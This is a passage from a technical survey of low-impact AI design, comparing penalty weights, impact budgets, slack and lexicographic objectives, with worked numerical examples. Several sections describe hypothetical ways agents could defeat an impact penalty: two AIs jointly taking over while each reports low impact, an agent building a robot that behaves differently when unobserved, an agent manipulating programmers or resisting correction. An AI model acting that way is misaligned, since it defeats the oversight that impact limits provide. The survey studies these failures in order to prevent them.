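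That choice may be easier than choosing λ itself. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints instead of fixed penalties, tests a simple classifier that had to classify accurately while keeping the average predicted probability of one class at 70% or more. Of 20 fixed penalty weights, only one, 2.15, gave a reasonable compromise, with an average of 75%. With the others, the average stayed near 50% or went toward 100%. When the weight adjusted itself, training reached the target at 15 of 20 adjustment speeds. The classifier didn't have to explore, though, so this test doesn't show whether a self-adjusting weight would keep an agent from learning to do nothing early in training.

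## Impact budgets and slack

A designer who can't find a good penalty weight can use an impact budget or slack instead. With an impact budget, the agent considers only plans whose impact stays within a cap and picks the one with the most task reward. With slack, it starts from the highest task reward it could earn and may give up a fixed amount of that reward to reduce side effects. Either method can select a useful plan that no penalty weight would select.

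### Useful plans that no weight selects

Suppose doing nothing has a reward of 0 and an impact of 0. A useful plan has a reward of 0.4 and an impact of 2, and a catastrophic plan has a reward of 1.0 and an impact of 4. With a penalty weight of λ, their scores are 0, 0.4 − 2λ and 1.0 − 4λ. The useful plan beats doing nothing only when λ is below 0.2, and it beats the catastrophic plan only when λ is above 0.3, so no λ makes the agent choose it. As the designer lowers λ, the agent switches directly from doing nothing to the catastrophic plan at λ = 0.25, however small the steps.

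The useful plan earns 0.2 reward per unit of impact, and the catastrophic plan earns 0.25. On a graph of reward against impact, the useful plan lies below the straight line joining the other two plans. A plan below such a line never has the highest weighted score, because the plan at one end of the line always scores higher. To reach the line, the useful plan would need a reward of 0.5.

An impact budget doesn't have this problem. Any budget from 2 to just under 4 excludes the catastrophic plan, and the useful plan has the higher reward of the two that remain. The catastrophic plan's reward makes no difference, which is why Hobson preferred a hard constraint and why TurnTrout found that the buffer for a cap depends only on the ratio of impacts.

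### Task reward first, then side effects

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) uses slack for agents already at work when someone notices a side effect. In its example, a robot pushes a box across a room as quickly as possible and dirties a rug, because its designers left rugs out of its model. The owner would like a clean rug but might accept some dirt if going around it took ten times as long. The paper avoids a weighted sum because the task comes first, the two quantities may have different units (minutes and cleaning costs), and weights are hard to tune.

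Their method is lexicographic: it ranks the objectives and handles them in order, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before looking at the second. The agent plans in three steps:

1. It finds the highest task reward it can expect, V*.
2. It keeps the policies that earn at least V* − δ, where δ is the slack.
3. Among these, it picks the policy with the smallest expected penalty for side effects.

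With a slack of zero, side effects only break ties between policies that are equally good at the task.

The formal version applies the limit to single actions. In each state, the agent may choose any action whose expected task reward is within (1 − γ)δ of the best, where γ is the discount factor and δ is the slack. Losing that much at every step adds up to a total discounted loss of δ, so the agent can't exceed its slack. But this rule can forbid detours whose total loss is within the slack. If γ is 0.95 and the slack is 1, the agent may lose only 0.05 per action, so it can't take a single action that loses 1. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work that ignored these limits, an approach that gives up the guarantee but may still work in practice.

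To choose δ, Saisubramanian and colleagues solve the task twice, once normally and once with every action that causes a side effect disabled. The difference in task reward is the smallest slack that lets the agent avoid all side effects. If the box's best route has an expected cost of 9 and its best route off the rug has an expected cost of 10, the slack is 1. If the agent can't do the task without side effects, the procedure returns infinity, and the user has to choose δ.

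### Box pushing and driving

The agent has to know which actions cause side effects before it can use this procedure. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' experiments, it learned this from feedback or exploration and used a statistical model to generalize to situations it hadn't seen. It then planned again with the learned penalties.

The experiments used two simulated worlds, each with five layouts on a 15 × 15 grid. In the first, the agent pushed a box, and every action cost 1. The side-effect penalty was 5 for pushing the box over one kind of surface and 10 for another. In the second, the agent drove a car, and each move cost 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. The penalty for driving through a puddle at high speed was 5, or 10 if the car splashed a pedestrian.

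The calculated slack was usually no more than 15% of the task's expected cost, so avoiding these side effects added little to that cost. When the agent could use between 40% and 100% of the calculated slack, more slack tended to reduce side effects, and the cost of the task hardly changed. In box-pushing layouts where every route caused side effects, the agent still reduced the damage with slack set at 15% of the task's cost.

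With 500 randomly chosen queries, the agent reduced side effects significantly, whether people gave exact penalties or only approved or disapproved of actions. When people disapproved of only severe side effects, the agent didn't learn about mild ones. Human demonstrations sometimes didn't help because they contained no information about places the demonstrator hadn't visited.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested an agent with a weighted penalty, adapted from Krakovna and colleagues' method. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported results for 0.8, which did best in training. With a learned model of side effects, this agent did poorly however much feedback it received. With a perfect model, it did much better and sometimes came close to an agent that knew all the side effects in advance. This suggests that the weighted agent was more sensitive to errors in the model, but it doesn't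 show that weights fail when the penalties are right.

If a rug covers the whole floor, the agent can't avoid crossing it, however much slack it has. For such cases, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) proposes letting a person change the room, for example by removing the rug. The person sets a tolerance for side effects, and the agent gets some slack in case the new layout makes its route longer.

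### Slack that permits only the catastrophe

Putting the task first is dangerous when the task reward is wrong. In the example with three plans, only the catastrophic plan earns the highest task reward, 1.0. The useful plan earns 0.6 less. With any slack below 0.6, the catastrophic plan is the only one allowed, so the agent chooses it regardless of its impact.

With a slack of at least 60% but less than 100%, the agent chooses the useful plan, because that plan has less impact than the catastrophe and doing nothing would give up more reward than the slack allows. But the designer would have to let the agent sacrifice more than half of the best possible score. With a slack of 15%, typical of the experiments, the agent would choose the catastrophe. The designer could calculate the 60% figure only if someone had already identified the catastrophic plan as a side effect to avoid, and then the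 designer could simply forbid that plan.

Saisubramanian and colleagues limit their method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. They also assume that the agent's model describes the task correctly. Slack therefore suits a robot that has a trusted objective and a few minor side effects nobody foresaw. Most work on impact penalties assumes instead that the objective may be badly wrong.

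### λ as the price of a budget

A constrained Markov decision process is the standard formal model for an agent with a budget. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent collects several kinds of reward or cost. It maximizes one of them and has to keep the others within limits. With one limit, B, on expected impact, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[\text{task reward}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{impact}] \le B,$$

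where π is the agent's policy and 𝔼 stands for the expected value. Slack reverses the roles, since the agent minimizes impact while keeping task reward above a limit.

To solve such a problem, researchers usually turn the limit into a charge:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{task reward}] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[\text{impact}] - B).$$

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The agent loses λ for each unit of impact above the budget B and gains λ for each unit below it. Since λB is the same for every policy, the agent ranks policies as it would under an ordinary impact penalty. At the right value, λ is the extra reward the agent could earn with one more unit of budget.

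Any plan that is best at some positive weight λ is also best under some budget. If a plan with an impact of 1 scores best at some λ, no other plan with an impact of 1 or less can earn more reward, because the other plan would then have scored higher at that λ. In the spam filter example, the filter is best at any λ between about 0.056 and 0.5, and under any budget from 1 to just under 10. But a plan can be best under a budget without being best at any positive λ, as the three plans above show.

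*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) contains a theorem that may seem to conflict with this. By the theorem, if some policy satisfies the limits with room to spare, the best value under the limits equals the best value of the penalized version at the right λ. Doing nothing always leaves room in a positive budget, so the theorem should apply to the three plans.

The theorem applies because it allows the agent to randomize. With a budget of 2, the agent can flip a coin, carrying out the catastrophic plan on heads and doing nothing on tails. Its expected impact is 2 and its expected reward is 0.5, which beats the useful plan's 0.4. At λ = 0.25, the penalized version also has a best value of 0.5, but the coin-flip policy has a 50% chance of catastrophe. With a budget of 3, that chance rises to 75%.

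An impact budget protects against catastrophe only if it applies to every possible outcome. A cap of 1 on average impact allows a plan with a 1% chance of an impact of 100 and no impact otherwise, because its expected impact is 1.

Even when the designer wants an average, choosing the right λ may not produce the right policy. At λ = 0.25, doing nothing, the coin flip and certain catastrophe all have the same score, so an agent that maximizes the score could choose any of them. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes this point in general. An ordinary decision process always has a best policy that doesn't randomize, so if the solution to the constrained problem has to randomize, maximizing the weighted score can't single it out.

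*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example without any catastrophe. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. If one region has a higher weight, the agent never visits the other. If the weights are equal but too high, it stays in one region forever, and if they are too low, it spends half its time at the point between them. At the value in between, all of these policies score the same as the correct one.

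Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the weights adjust themselves, as in the training methods described earlier, but continue this after training, while the agent acts. They prove that the agent then meets its requirements in the long run and earns nearly the best possible reward, although no single policy along the way has to be optimal. This works well for visiting regions, but with the three plans and an average budget of 2, λ would hover around 0.25 and the agent would alternate between doing nothing and carrying out the catastrophe.

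### Budgets that apply to every outcome

Forbidding the agent to randomize doesn't fully solve this problem. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves a zero-gap theorem for policies that never randomize in continuous-state environments. The proof relies on the fact that any average of two achievable results is also achievable. An agent can get the effect of a coin flip by basing its actions on tiny variations in its surroundings, such as the exact temperature.

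Banning randomization also makes planning harder. If the agent can randomize, it can find its best policy by solving a linear program, which can be done efficiently. Without randomization, even checking whether any policy satisfies a general set of limits is NP-hard, according to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, so no efficient method is known.

An agent can enforce a budget on every outcome by tracking how much of it remains. If it has a budget of 3 and takes an action with an impact of 1, it then plans with a budget of 2. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* does this by adding the budget to the agent's state and letting the agent choose how much to allow itself later. This makes each planning step as hard as the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable items that fit under a weight limit, so the method rounds budgets to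 get an approximate answer quickly.

### Thresholds and curved penalties

In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) kept task reward and impact as separate numbers and tested several lexicographic rules, which rank the objectives, for choosing between actions. Under one rule, the agent treats all actions that keep impact within a threshold as equally safe and picks the one with the most task reward. This rule selects the same plan as a budget, except that if nothing meets the threshold, the agent takes the option with the least impact.

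These experiments showed that such rules work badly with noisy estimates. Suppose the threshold is 3.9 and the agent estimates the catastrophe's impact as 3.8 instead of 4. The agent then treats the catastrophe as safe and chooses it for its higher reward. A threshold of 3 would leave more room for error. With a weighted penalty, the same underestimate would change the catastrophe's score by only 0.2λ. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) treats sensitivity to overestimated values as a general problem for agents that learn several objectives in this way.

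Thresholded learning can also fail to account for impact that has already happened. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* notes that a common version ignores the rewards an agent has received so far. If the threshold is an impact budget, the agent could use it up and then act as though the full budget remained.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, replaced the threshold with a smooth curve, partly because a designer may not know where to set it. One of their formulas keeps task reward linear and squares impact. The three plans then score 0, 0.4 − 4λ and 1.0 − 16λ, and the agent chooses the useful plan when λ is between 0.05 and 0.1. A curved penalty can therefore lead the agent to choose a plan that it wouldn't choose under any linear penalty. This is less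 reliable than a budget, though. If the catastrophe's impact were 3, no value of λ would make the agent choose the useful plan under the squared penalty, but a budget of 2.5 would still work.

The agent has to apply the curve to a plan's total impact. If it applied a squared penalty to each step instead, it could split an impact of 4 into four steps of 1 and reduce its penalty from 16 to 4. Smith and colleagues applied their curves to the agent's estimates of total future reward and impact.

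Smith and colleagues compared their formulas with Vamplew and colleagues' threshold in four small gridworlds. In one, the agent could reach its goal in 6 moves by leaving doors open, in 8 by closing them behind it (the intended solution), or in 10 by going around. Agents using the most successful formula, which applies a logarithm to gains and an exponential to losses, learned faster than those using the threshold. Smith and colleagues also warn that an agent with dozens of strictly protected objectives would usually do nothing, since almost any action makes at least one of them worse.

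### Strict priority for safety

Some recent proposals put safety above the task with no slack or threshold. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) is about corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown. It ranks usefulness below obeying commands, keeping the off-switch working and having a low impact, which it measures with a version of AUP. In its model, an agent that follows this ranking waits and preserves the switch in cases where an agent maximizing expected reward would not. The paper also proves that an agent can be corrigible without benefiting people overall.

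Under strict priority, no gain in a lower objective can make up for even a tiny loss in a higher one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which derives such rankings from axioms about preferences, notes this consequence. If low impact strictly outranks the task, the agent in the three-plan example does nothing, because both other plans have some impact. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) favors ranked objectives but acknowledges a similar difficulty: every car journey has some chance of killing someone, so an agent that puts "do not kill" first might refuse to drive out for coffee. For the agent to get the coffee, the designer must again set a threshold, this time for acceptable risk.

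Other researchers keep the slack and extend it to new settings. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains neural networks on the highest-priority objective first, then on the next while limiting any loss on the first. The algorithm, not the designer, sets the Lagrange multipliers that enforce this limit. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, apply slack to groups of agents whose actions are harmful only in combination. In two test domains, agents that coordinated caused fewer side effects than agents that didn't. Rustagi (2025), in *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, lets the ranking of objectives change with the situation.

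### What the designer has to know

Each method requires the designer to supply a different kind of number.

| Method | What the designer has to judge | Settings that select the useful plan |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight λ | How much reward a unit of impact is worth | None |
| Squared penalty with weight λ | The same, and how steeply the penalty should rise | λ between 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Impact budget B | The impact of useful plans and of catastrophes | B from 2 to just under 4 |
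| Slack δ | How much task reward the agent must give up to be safe | δ from 0.6 to just under 1 |

A budget doesn't depend on the scale of the task reward, but the designer has to know what a given value of the impact measure amounts to in practice. A user can set slack without knowing the scale of impact, because slack can be expressed in terms of the task, for example as "at most 20% slower than the fastest route".

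Budgets and slack also have a fault that weights don't. Within the limit they set, the agent accepts any loss on one objective for any gain on the other, however small. Suppose a fourth plan has a reward of 0.401 and an impact of 3. With a budget of 3, the agent prefers it to the useful plan, adding a whole unit of impact for 0.001 more reward. An agent with slack can waste task reward in the same way. In an example from Saisubramanian and colleagues' 2022 article, the algorithm gives up half of the best task value to avoid all side effects, even though giving up a quarter would leave an expected penalty of only 3.

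A designer can reduce this waste by combining a budget with a small penalty weight. A budget of 3 rules out the catastrophe, and any λ between 0.001 and 0.2 makes the agent choose the useful plan over both the wasteful one and doing nothing. The weight no longer has to prevent a catastrophe, so the designer can be wrong about it by a large factor. The budget still has to suit the task, since an agent with a budget of 3 cannot do a job that requires an impact of 5.

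## One setting for small and ambitious tasks

An impact limit that suits one task can make another impossible. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that an asteroid is heading for Earth and that someone asks a low-impact AI to aim the laser that could deflect it. The AI won't do it, because the asteroid hits Earth in its baseline world and saving everyone would be one of the largest possible changes to that world.

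An ambitious task is one in which even an acceptable plan has a large impact, and deflecting the asteroid is an extreme case. Such a task isn't necessarily difficult. Aiming the laser takes only two numbers, though the fate of humanity depends on them. A difficult task can also have a small result. Naiff and Goel discuss a problem from Yudkowsky in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. That would require technology far beyond what existed when they wrote in 2023, but would only produce two strawberries on a plate.

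### How ambition uses up the safe range

Suppose a designer wants to use one impact allowance R, the inverse of the penalty weight λ, for several tasks. The mildest catastrophe has an impact of 1,000. As in the example for Turner's buffer criterion, satisfactory plans earn between 0.4 and 0.7 out of 1. S is the largest impact of any satisfactory plan. The agent is certain to do satisfactory work once R reaches S/0.3, and no catastrophe can score best until R reaches (1,000 − S)/0.6. The values of S below are invented.

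| Task | S | Satisfactory work from R = | No catastrophe below R = | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching coffee | 1 | 3.3 | 1,665 | 500 |
| Running a factory | 100 | 333 | 1,500 | 4.5 |
| Rebuilding a city's power grid | 250 | 833 | 1,250 | 1.5 |
| Damming a major river | 333 | 1,110 | 1,110 | 1 |
| Relocating a city | 500 | 1,667 | 833 | 0.5 |

The guarantee disappears once satisfactory plans have a third of the impact of the mildest catastrophe. The more generous bound, which assumes that the agent finds the plan earning 0.7, extends this threshold to a half. A safe range may still exist beyond that point if the agent has few other plans. If it can only do nothing, carry out a plan that earns 0.7, or cause a catastrophe that earns 1, the range closes when S reaches 700, because both plans then overtake doing nothing at R = 1,000.

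An allowance of 1,000 is within the range for the coffee, the factory and the power grid, so one setting can prevent catastrophe in all three. But a shared setting has to be loose enough for the most ambitious task, which makes the agent careless with the small ones. At R = 1,000, the agent accepts 10 extra units of impact for 0.01 more reward. That is minor when rebuilding a power grid, but it is ten times the impact of fetching the coffee. With an allowance of 4, the coffee agent would accept only 0.04 extra units for the same gain.

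The tasks' rewards also have to be on the same scale. The four SafeLife tasks that shared one AUP weight were similar in reward and size.

There may be no setting of R that makes the agent stop the asteroid carefully. Suppose the impact measure counts, in millions, the people whose survival depends on the agent, and the asteroid would kill all 8,000 million. A careful plan earns 0.9 and has an impact of 8,000. A reckless plan earns 1.0 and has an impact of 8,001, because it diverts so much electricity to the laser that a million people die. As R rises, the reckless plan begins to score higher than doing nothing at 8,001, while the careful plan would need an R of 8,889, so the agent never chooses the careful plan.

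The same million deaths would be easy to prevent in a small task. If the careful plan had an impact of 1 and the reckless plan an impact of 2, the agent would choose the careful plan at any R between about 1.1 and 10. The asteroid adds nearly 8,000 to the impact of both plans, just as publicity or chaotic weather adds a large constant to the impact of everything an agent does.

### A separate setting for each task

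The designer could choose a new R for each task, perhaps 10 for the coffee and 500 for the factory. To do this, someone has to know roughly how much impact an acceptable plan requires. The designer can't foresee every task, and the person ordering the coffee probably doesn't know the units of the impact measure.

A designer who searches for R still has to know whether the task is ambitious before choosing the step size. Tripling R at each step can't skip the safe range for the coffee or the factory, where the ratios are 500 and 4.5. The power grid has a ratio of only 1.5, so the same search could jump from an inert agent to a catastrophe.

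Another option is to split an ambitious job into small tasks and keep a strict setting for each. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together even if none does alone. The article *low impact* points out another problem, which is that an agent that plans across tasks may have a reason to influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact.

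### Exempting the purpose of the task

A designer can exempt the intended effect from the penalty instead of loosening the whole penalty. Without an exemption, the agent may try to cancel that effect. *Low impact* gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the world's death rate where it was. An agent that somehow deflected the asteroid could likewise lower its measured impact by destroying what the asteroid would have destroyed.

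Lindner and colleagues attribute this behavior to designers rewarding the agent for completing the task but usually not for the consequences that made the task worth doing, so nothing offsets the penalty on those consequences. They suggest using a causal graph to find what follows from the goal, and keeping the agent from interfering with those consequences. The agent could still undo its other effects, for example by closing a door it had opened on the way to the shops. This approach suits tasks with a definite goal state, but they leave open how to extend it to tasks that earn reward continually, such as running a factory.

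Exempting all of a task's consequences from the impact penalty permits too much. In another example from *low impact*, an AI paints all cars pink. People should be free to notice the new color, but the exemption would also cover the spread of any self-replicating pink nanomachines in the paint. Exempting only the consequences shared by most ways of doing the task would still allow a typical radiation leak when an AI shuts down a nuclear plant, even though the AI should try to prevent one.

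The designer has to draw on human values to separate good consequences from bad ones, and an impact measure was supposed to make that unnecessary. Operators could instead list a few permitted consequences. For a cancer cure, the list might be that people feel healthier and a larger population uses more resources. For the asteroid, it would have to cover everything people do after surviving.

Armstrong and Levinstein make a narrower exemption, for the content of a message. When the AI is off, another device sends a random message, so any message has some chance of appearing without the AI. The impact measure compares a world where the AI sent a particular message with one where the device sent the same message, so the effects of the content cancel out. If the AI also copied itself onto other computers, the measure would still penalize that difference.

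The AI can now send the laser's coordinates under even the strictest penalty. But the penalty no longer covers the message's effects, so an AI with a flawed task reward could aim the laser at a city. If the AI can send text, it could persuade readers to do something disastrous. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the method only confines the danger to the output, where it may still be severe.

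### Conditioning on an announced success

They also suggest exempting a result instead of a message. Suppose investors want stock tips from an AI and plan to announce that the advice was good if their fortune grows tenfold within a year. The impact measure considers only worlds in which they make this announcement, and compares those with the AI to those without it. The AI therefore has to leave the world looking as it would if a lucky random tip had made them rich. A tip that worked by wrecking the economy would still count as having a large impact.

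The announcement only selects which worlds to compare. It is a reliable sign of success in worlds without the AI, and the penalty keeps the AI's world close to those worlds. An AI whose goal was to cause the announcement would be dangerous, because it could get the announcement without the success.

The method requires that success without the AI isn't too unlikely. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the best performer. They call such an AI a "probability pump" because it takes a result that people could have achieved by luck and makes it likely.

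Ambitious tasks are harder to achieve by luck. Suppose each of the laser's two coordinates has 1,000 settings, so a random aim deflects the asteroid once in a million tries. Suppose also that people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistakenly announcing success. In about 99% of the worlds where people announce success without the AI, they are wrong and the asteroid hits. An AI that tried to match those worlds would let it hit.

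### Two agents with half an answer each

Armstrong and Levinstein's solution for the asteroid uses two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice's goal is to give the correct x-coordinate, and Bob's is to give the correct y-coordinate. Each optimizes only for worlds in which the other is off, even if it calculates that the other is almost certainly on. Without Bob, the y-coordinate would be wrong and the laser would miss, so Alice can give the correct x-coordinate with almost no impact. The same holds for Bob. Both give the correct coordinate, and the laser deflects the asteroid.

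Each agent calculates that an acceptable plan has almost no impact. The gap in impact between that plan and a catastrophe is as wide as it is for fetching coffee, so the same strict setting would work. An attempt by Alice to escape and take over the world would have a large impact even without Bob, so the penalty would still discourage it.

The method can also work for a task that doesn't divide naturally in two. For a yes-or-no question, Alice can either give her answer or reverse it, depending on the solution to an unrelated puzzle. Bob gives that solution, so both outputs are needed to learn the answer.

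The weakness is that each agent ignores what happens when the other is on, although both are in fact on. One consequence, which the post *high impact from low impact continued* calls a critical flaw, is that Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. By Alice's standard, the robot has a low impact whatever it does when Bob is on. The post suggests also requiring that a superintelligent observer be unable to tell from Alice's output that Bob's state matters, but acknowledges that this idea still has flaws.

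Armstrong and Levinstein considered having each AI learn general concepts of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", and apply them when the other AI is on. But an AI could also learn the rule "if the other AI is off, nothing happens, and if it is on, a nuclear war starts". This rule is harmless in every world the AI cares about, because the other AI is off in all of them. The rule looks artificial to a person, but Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to exclude such rules formally.

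In a comment on Armstrong's *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), Vanessa Kosoy objected that even a correct x-coordinate could be dangerous, because an AI that has to work out the physics for itself might find a number that also influences the world in unintended ways. Kosoy argued that if people already have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they could build a safe mathematical oracle to solve the problem.

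The scheme also depends on the agents not finding out about each other. If Alice and Bob are robots that can move around, each will see that the other is on but have to act as though it were off, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behavior to become undefined. This rules out most jobs that require continual contact with the world, including running a factory. In a later version, from *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, the AIs design the motivations of robots that do move around. The task is also less ambitious, because the asteroid might miss anyway and a well-aimed laser only cuts the odds of a collision about tenfold.

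Two agents can get around an impact penalty in a similar way by accident. *Low impact* describes two AIs that share a task, each of which would take over if the other stopped. Each calculates that the result would be nearly the same without its own contribution, so each assigns itself almost no impact, however much the two change the world together.

### Acting before the objective is known

None of these methods provides a way to decide how cautious an agent should be. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) derives a penalty weight from a model of the agent's situation. The agent starts to act with only a probability distribution over what its true reward function might be. At some later step, a person reveals the reward function, and the agent then pursues it as well as it can. Before then, the agent is like an Uber driver without a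 passenger, who waits within easy reach of many likely customers.

Until the person reveals the objective, the best policy balances the average reward over the possible objectives against the ability to pursue whichever one turns out to be true. If the agent has the same chance p of learning the objective at every step, it should maximize

$$\bar R(s) - \frac{p}{1-p}\left(\mathbb{E}[V^*(s^{\varnothing})] - \mathbb{E}[V^*(s)]\right).$$

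R̄(s) is the average reward in the current state s. V* is the total future reward the agent could earn if it knew the objective, and the formula averages this over the possible objectives. The state s^∅ is where the agent would be under a default policy, such as doing nothing. The formula applies an impact penalty with a weight of λ = p/(1 − p). The agent also has to multiply its discount factor γ by 1 − p, so it discounts later steps more heavily. This result surprised Turner, according to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

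In this model, λ depends only on how soon the agent will learn the objective. Uncertainty about the objective affects the size of the penalty instead. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the owner values a vase, and that breaking it would then cost 50 units of future reward. The expected loss is 5, and the agent incurs a penalty of 5λ at every step for as long as the vase stays broken. If the chance were 1%, the penalty would be a tenth as large. With γ at 0.996, the penalties are:

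| Expected wait (steps) | λ | Penalty per step | Total if the agent never repairs the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.051 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 1.0 |

A longer wait to learn the true objective justifies less caution, mainly about damage that the agent can repair. As the wait grows from 10 steps to 1,000, the penalty per step falls about a hundredfold, but the total penalty for permanent damage falls only to about a fifth of its original value. An agent that never learns the true objective should maximize the average reward.

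The formula also treats the asteroid differently than AUP does. AUP penalizes every change in what the agent could achieve, while this formula gives the agent a bonus for ending up more capable than it would have been by doing nothing. If most of the possible objectives require an inhabited Earth, the agent has a strong reason to deflect the asteroid.

The same bonus rewards the agent for gaining power. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing the world with people might prevent them from correcting it. This can't happen in their model, because the person reveals the objective at a time that doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

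If the model holds, one weight could serve tasks of any size, as long as the agent's expected wait for the true objective stays the same. But the designer has to assign a probability to each possible objective and measure all the objectives on the same scale. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this distribution is hard to specify. They think existing penalties produce policies that are fairly insensitive to it, though they haven't proved this.

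### Testing the model in two gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested the idea in Options, where the agent can push a box into a corner, and Damage, where it can bump into a person. They compared an AUP agent with one without a penalty. Each acted for 10 steps without seeing the true objective. Its score was the true reward from those steps plus the most it could earn afterward.

They scored both agents on 1,000 random objectives, on the intended objective (reach the goal without the side effect), and on its exact opposite. The table gives the AUP agent's advantage in score.

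| Objective | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random, average advantage | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random, median advantage | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Random, share where AUP scored higher | 78% | 49% |
| Intended | 472 | 495 |
| Opposite of intended | −2 | −20 |

The AUP agent did far better on the intended objective and lost little on the opposite one, so it had stayed able to pursue either. As Turner and colleagues say, the first result is unsurprising because they designed AUP to pass these tests. In Damage, the penalty typically made almost no difference on random objectives, and they didn't know why.

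The experiment supports using their score to measure side effects, but it doesn't test the formula for λ, because the AUP agent's weight was 0.01 throughout and the objective always arrived at step 10. A variant that penalized gains in ability and rewarded losses produced the same policies as AUP, so these gridworlds also can't show which changes a penalty should count.

### Christiano's doubt about ambitious tasks

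Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned whether low impact suits the tasks that matter most. People will want powerful AI to help enforce agreements about dangerous technologies, build better-aligned AI and improve institutions. He asked in what sense a disaster would have more impact than this work. If it wouldn't, there is no gap between their impacts for a buffer.

Christiano also expected the world to go wrong gradually, as AI made it change faster than people could follow, rather than through one agent's unexpectedly large action. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes a passage in which Christiano says low impact is what people would need if they could build an AI that transforms the world, had all decided not to, and mainly feared doing so by accident. Christiano thought this situation worth planning for but quite unlikely.

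Turner replied that limiting each agent's impact would at least slow such changes, and would prevent any single agent from suddenly becoming much more capable. Low-impact AIs might also answer technical questions that help people solve alignment, though Turner conceded that using the answers wouldn't itself be low impact. As with the exempted message, the content of the answers can do good or harm on a scale that the penalty doesn't limit.

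Other replies give impact measures a narrower purpose. The post *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* suggests that some critics fault them for failing at something nobody designed them to do. A contributor to the original discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, distinguishes AI that is safe for general use from AI that is safe enough for reducing existential risk. For the second purpose, people might accept non-catastrophic side effects.

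But reducing existential risk is itself an ambitious task. *Low impact* considers an AI that carries out one step in a plan to keep a hostile AI from consuming the galaxies. If the penalty counts the effect on those galaxies, that effect may outweigh every other side effect, or the penalty may give the AI a reason to make the plan less likely to work.

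## Adjusting the penalty weight during deployment

If no single penalty weight suits every task, a system could change the weight as it works. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati describe a method that raises the weight, λ, each time the agent causes harm and lowers it while nothing goes wrong. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of harm instead of a weight. Under certain assumptions, the average harm ends up at or below that rate.

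### Departures from a safe default

At each step, the agent has a list of possible actions. One of them is always a safe default, such as doing nothing or leaving the decision to a person. The agent gives each action a a utility score U(a), which plays the part of the task reward. Several evaluators, which may be smaller AI models or simple rules, also score each action. The penalty is the total difference between the evaluators' scores for an action and their scores for the default, a₀:

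$$\Delta(a) = \sum_i \left|q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)\right|,$$

where qᵢ is the score from evaluator i. The agent takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a) and chooses the default if there is a tie.

This is the AUP penalty, but with evaluators' scores instead of the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals. Overman and Bayati leave out AUP's scaling term because they adjust λ anyway.

Suppose three evaluators score the default 8, 9 and 8, and score a bolder action 5, 9 and 9. The penalty is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. If the bolder action has a utility of 7 and the default has 4, the agent takes the bolder action when λ is below (7 − 4)/4 = 0.75. The third evaluator's higher score for the bolder action still adds to the penalty, as gains do in AUP.

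### Nine clean steps for each violation

After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(\ell - \alpha).$$

Here α is the target rate of harm (unrelated to the α in Turner's buffer), and η sets how fast λ changes. With η = 0.1 and a target of 10%, a violation with a loss of 1 adds 0.09 to λ and a clean step subtracts 0.01, so nine clean steps cancel one violation.

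The rule comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023), which extends conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use past errors to decide how cautious the next prediction should be. Lekeufack and colleagues used the rule to steer a simulated robot among pedestrians, with λ multiplying the reward for keeping away from people. The robot stayed safe when η was large enough for it to adapt quickly to people nearby, but hit people when η was close to zero.

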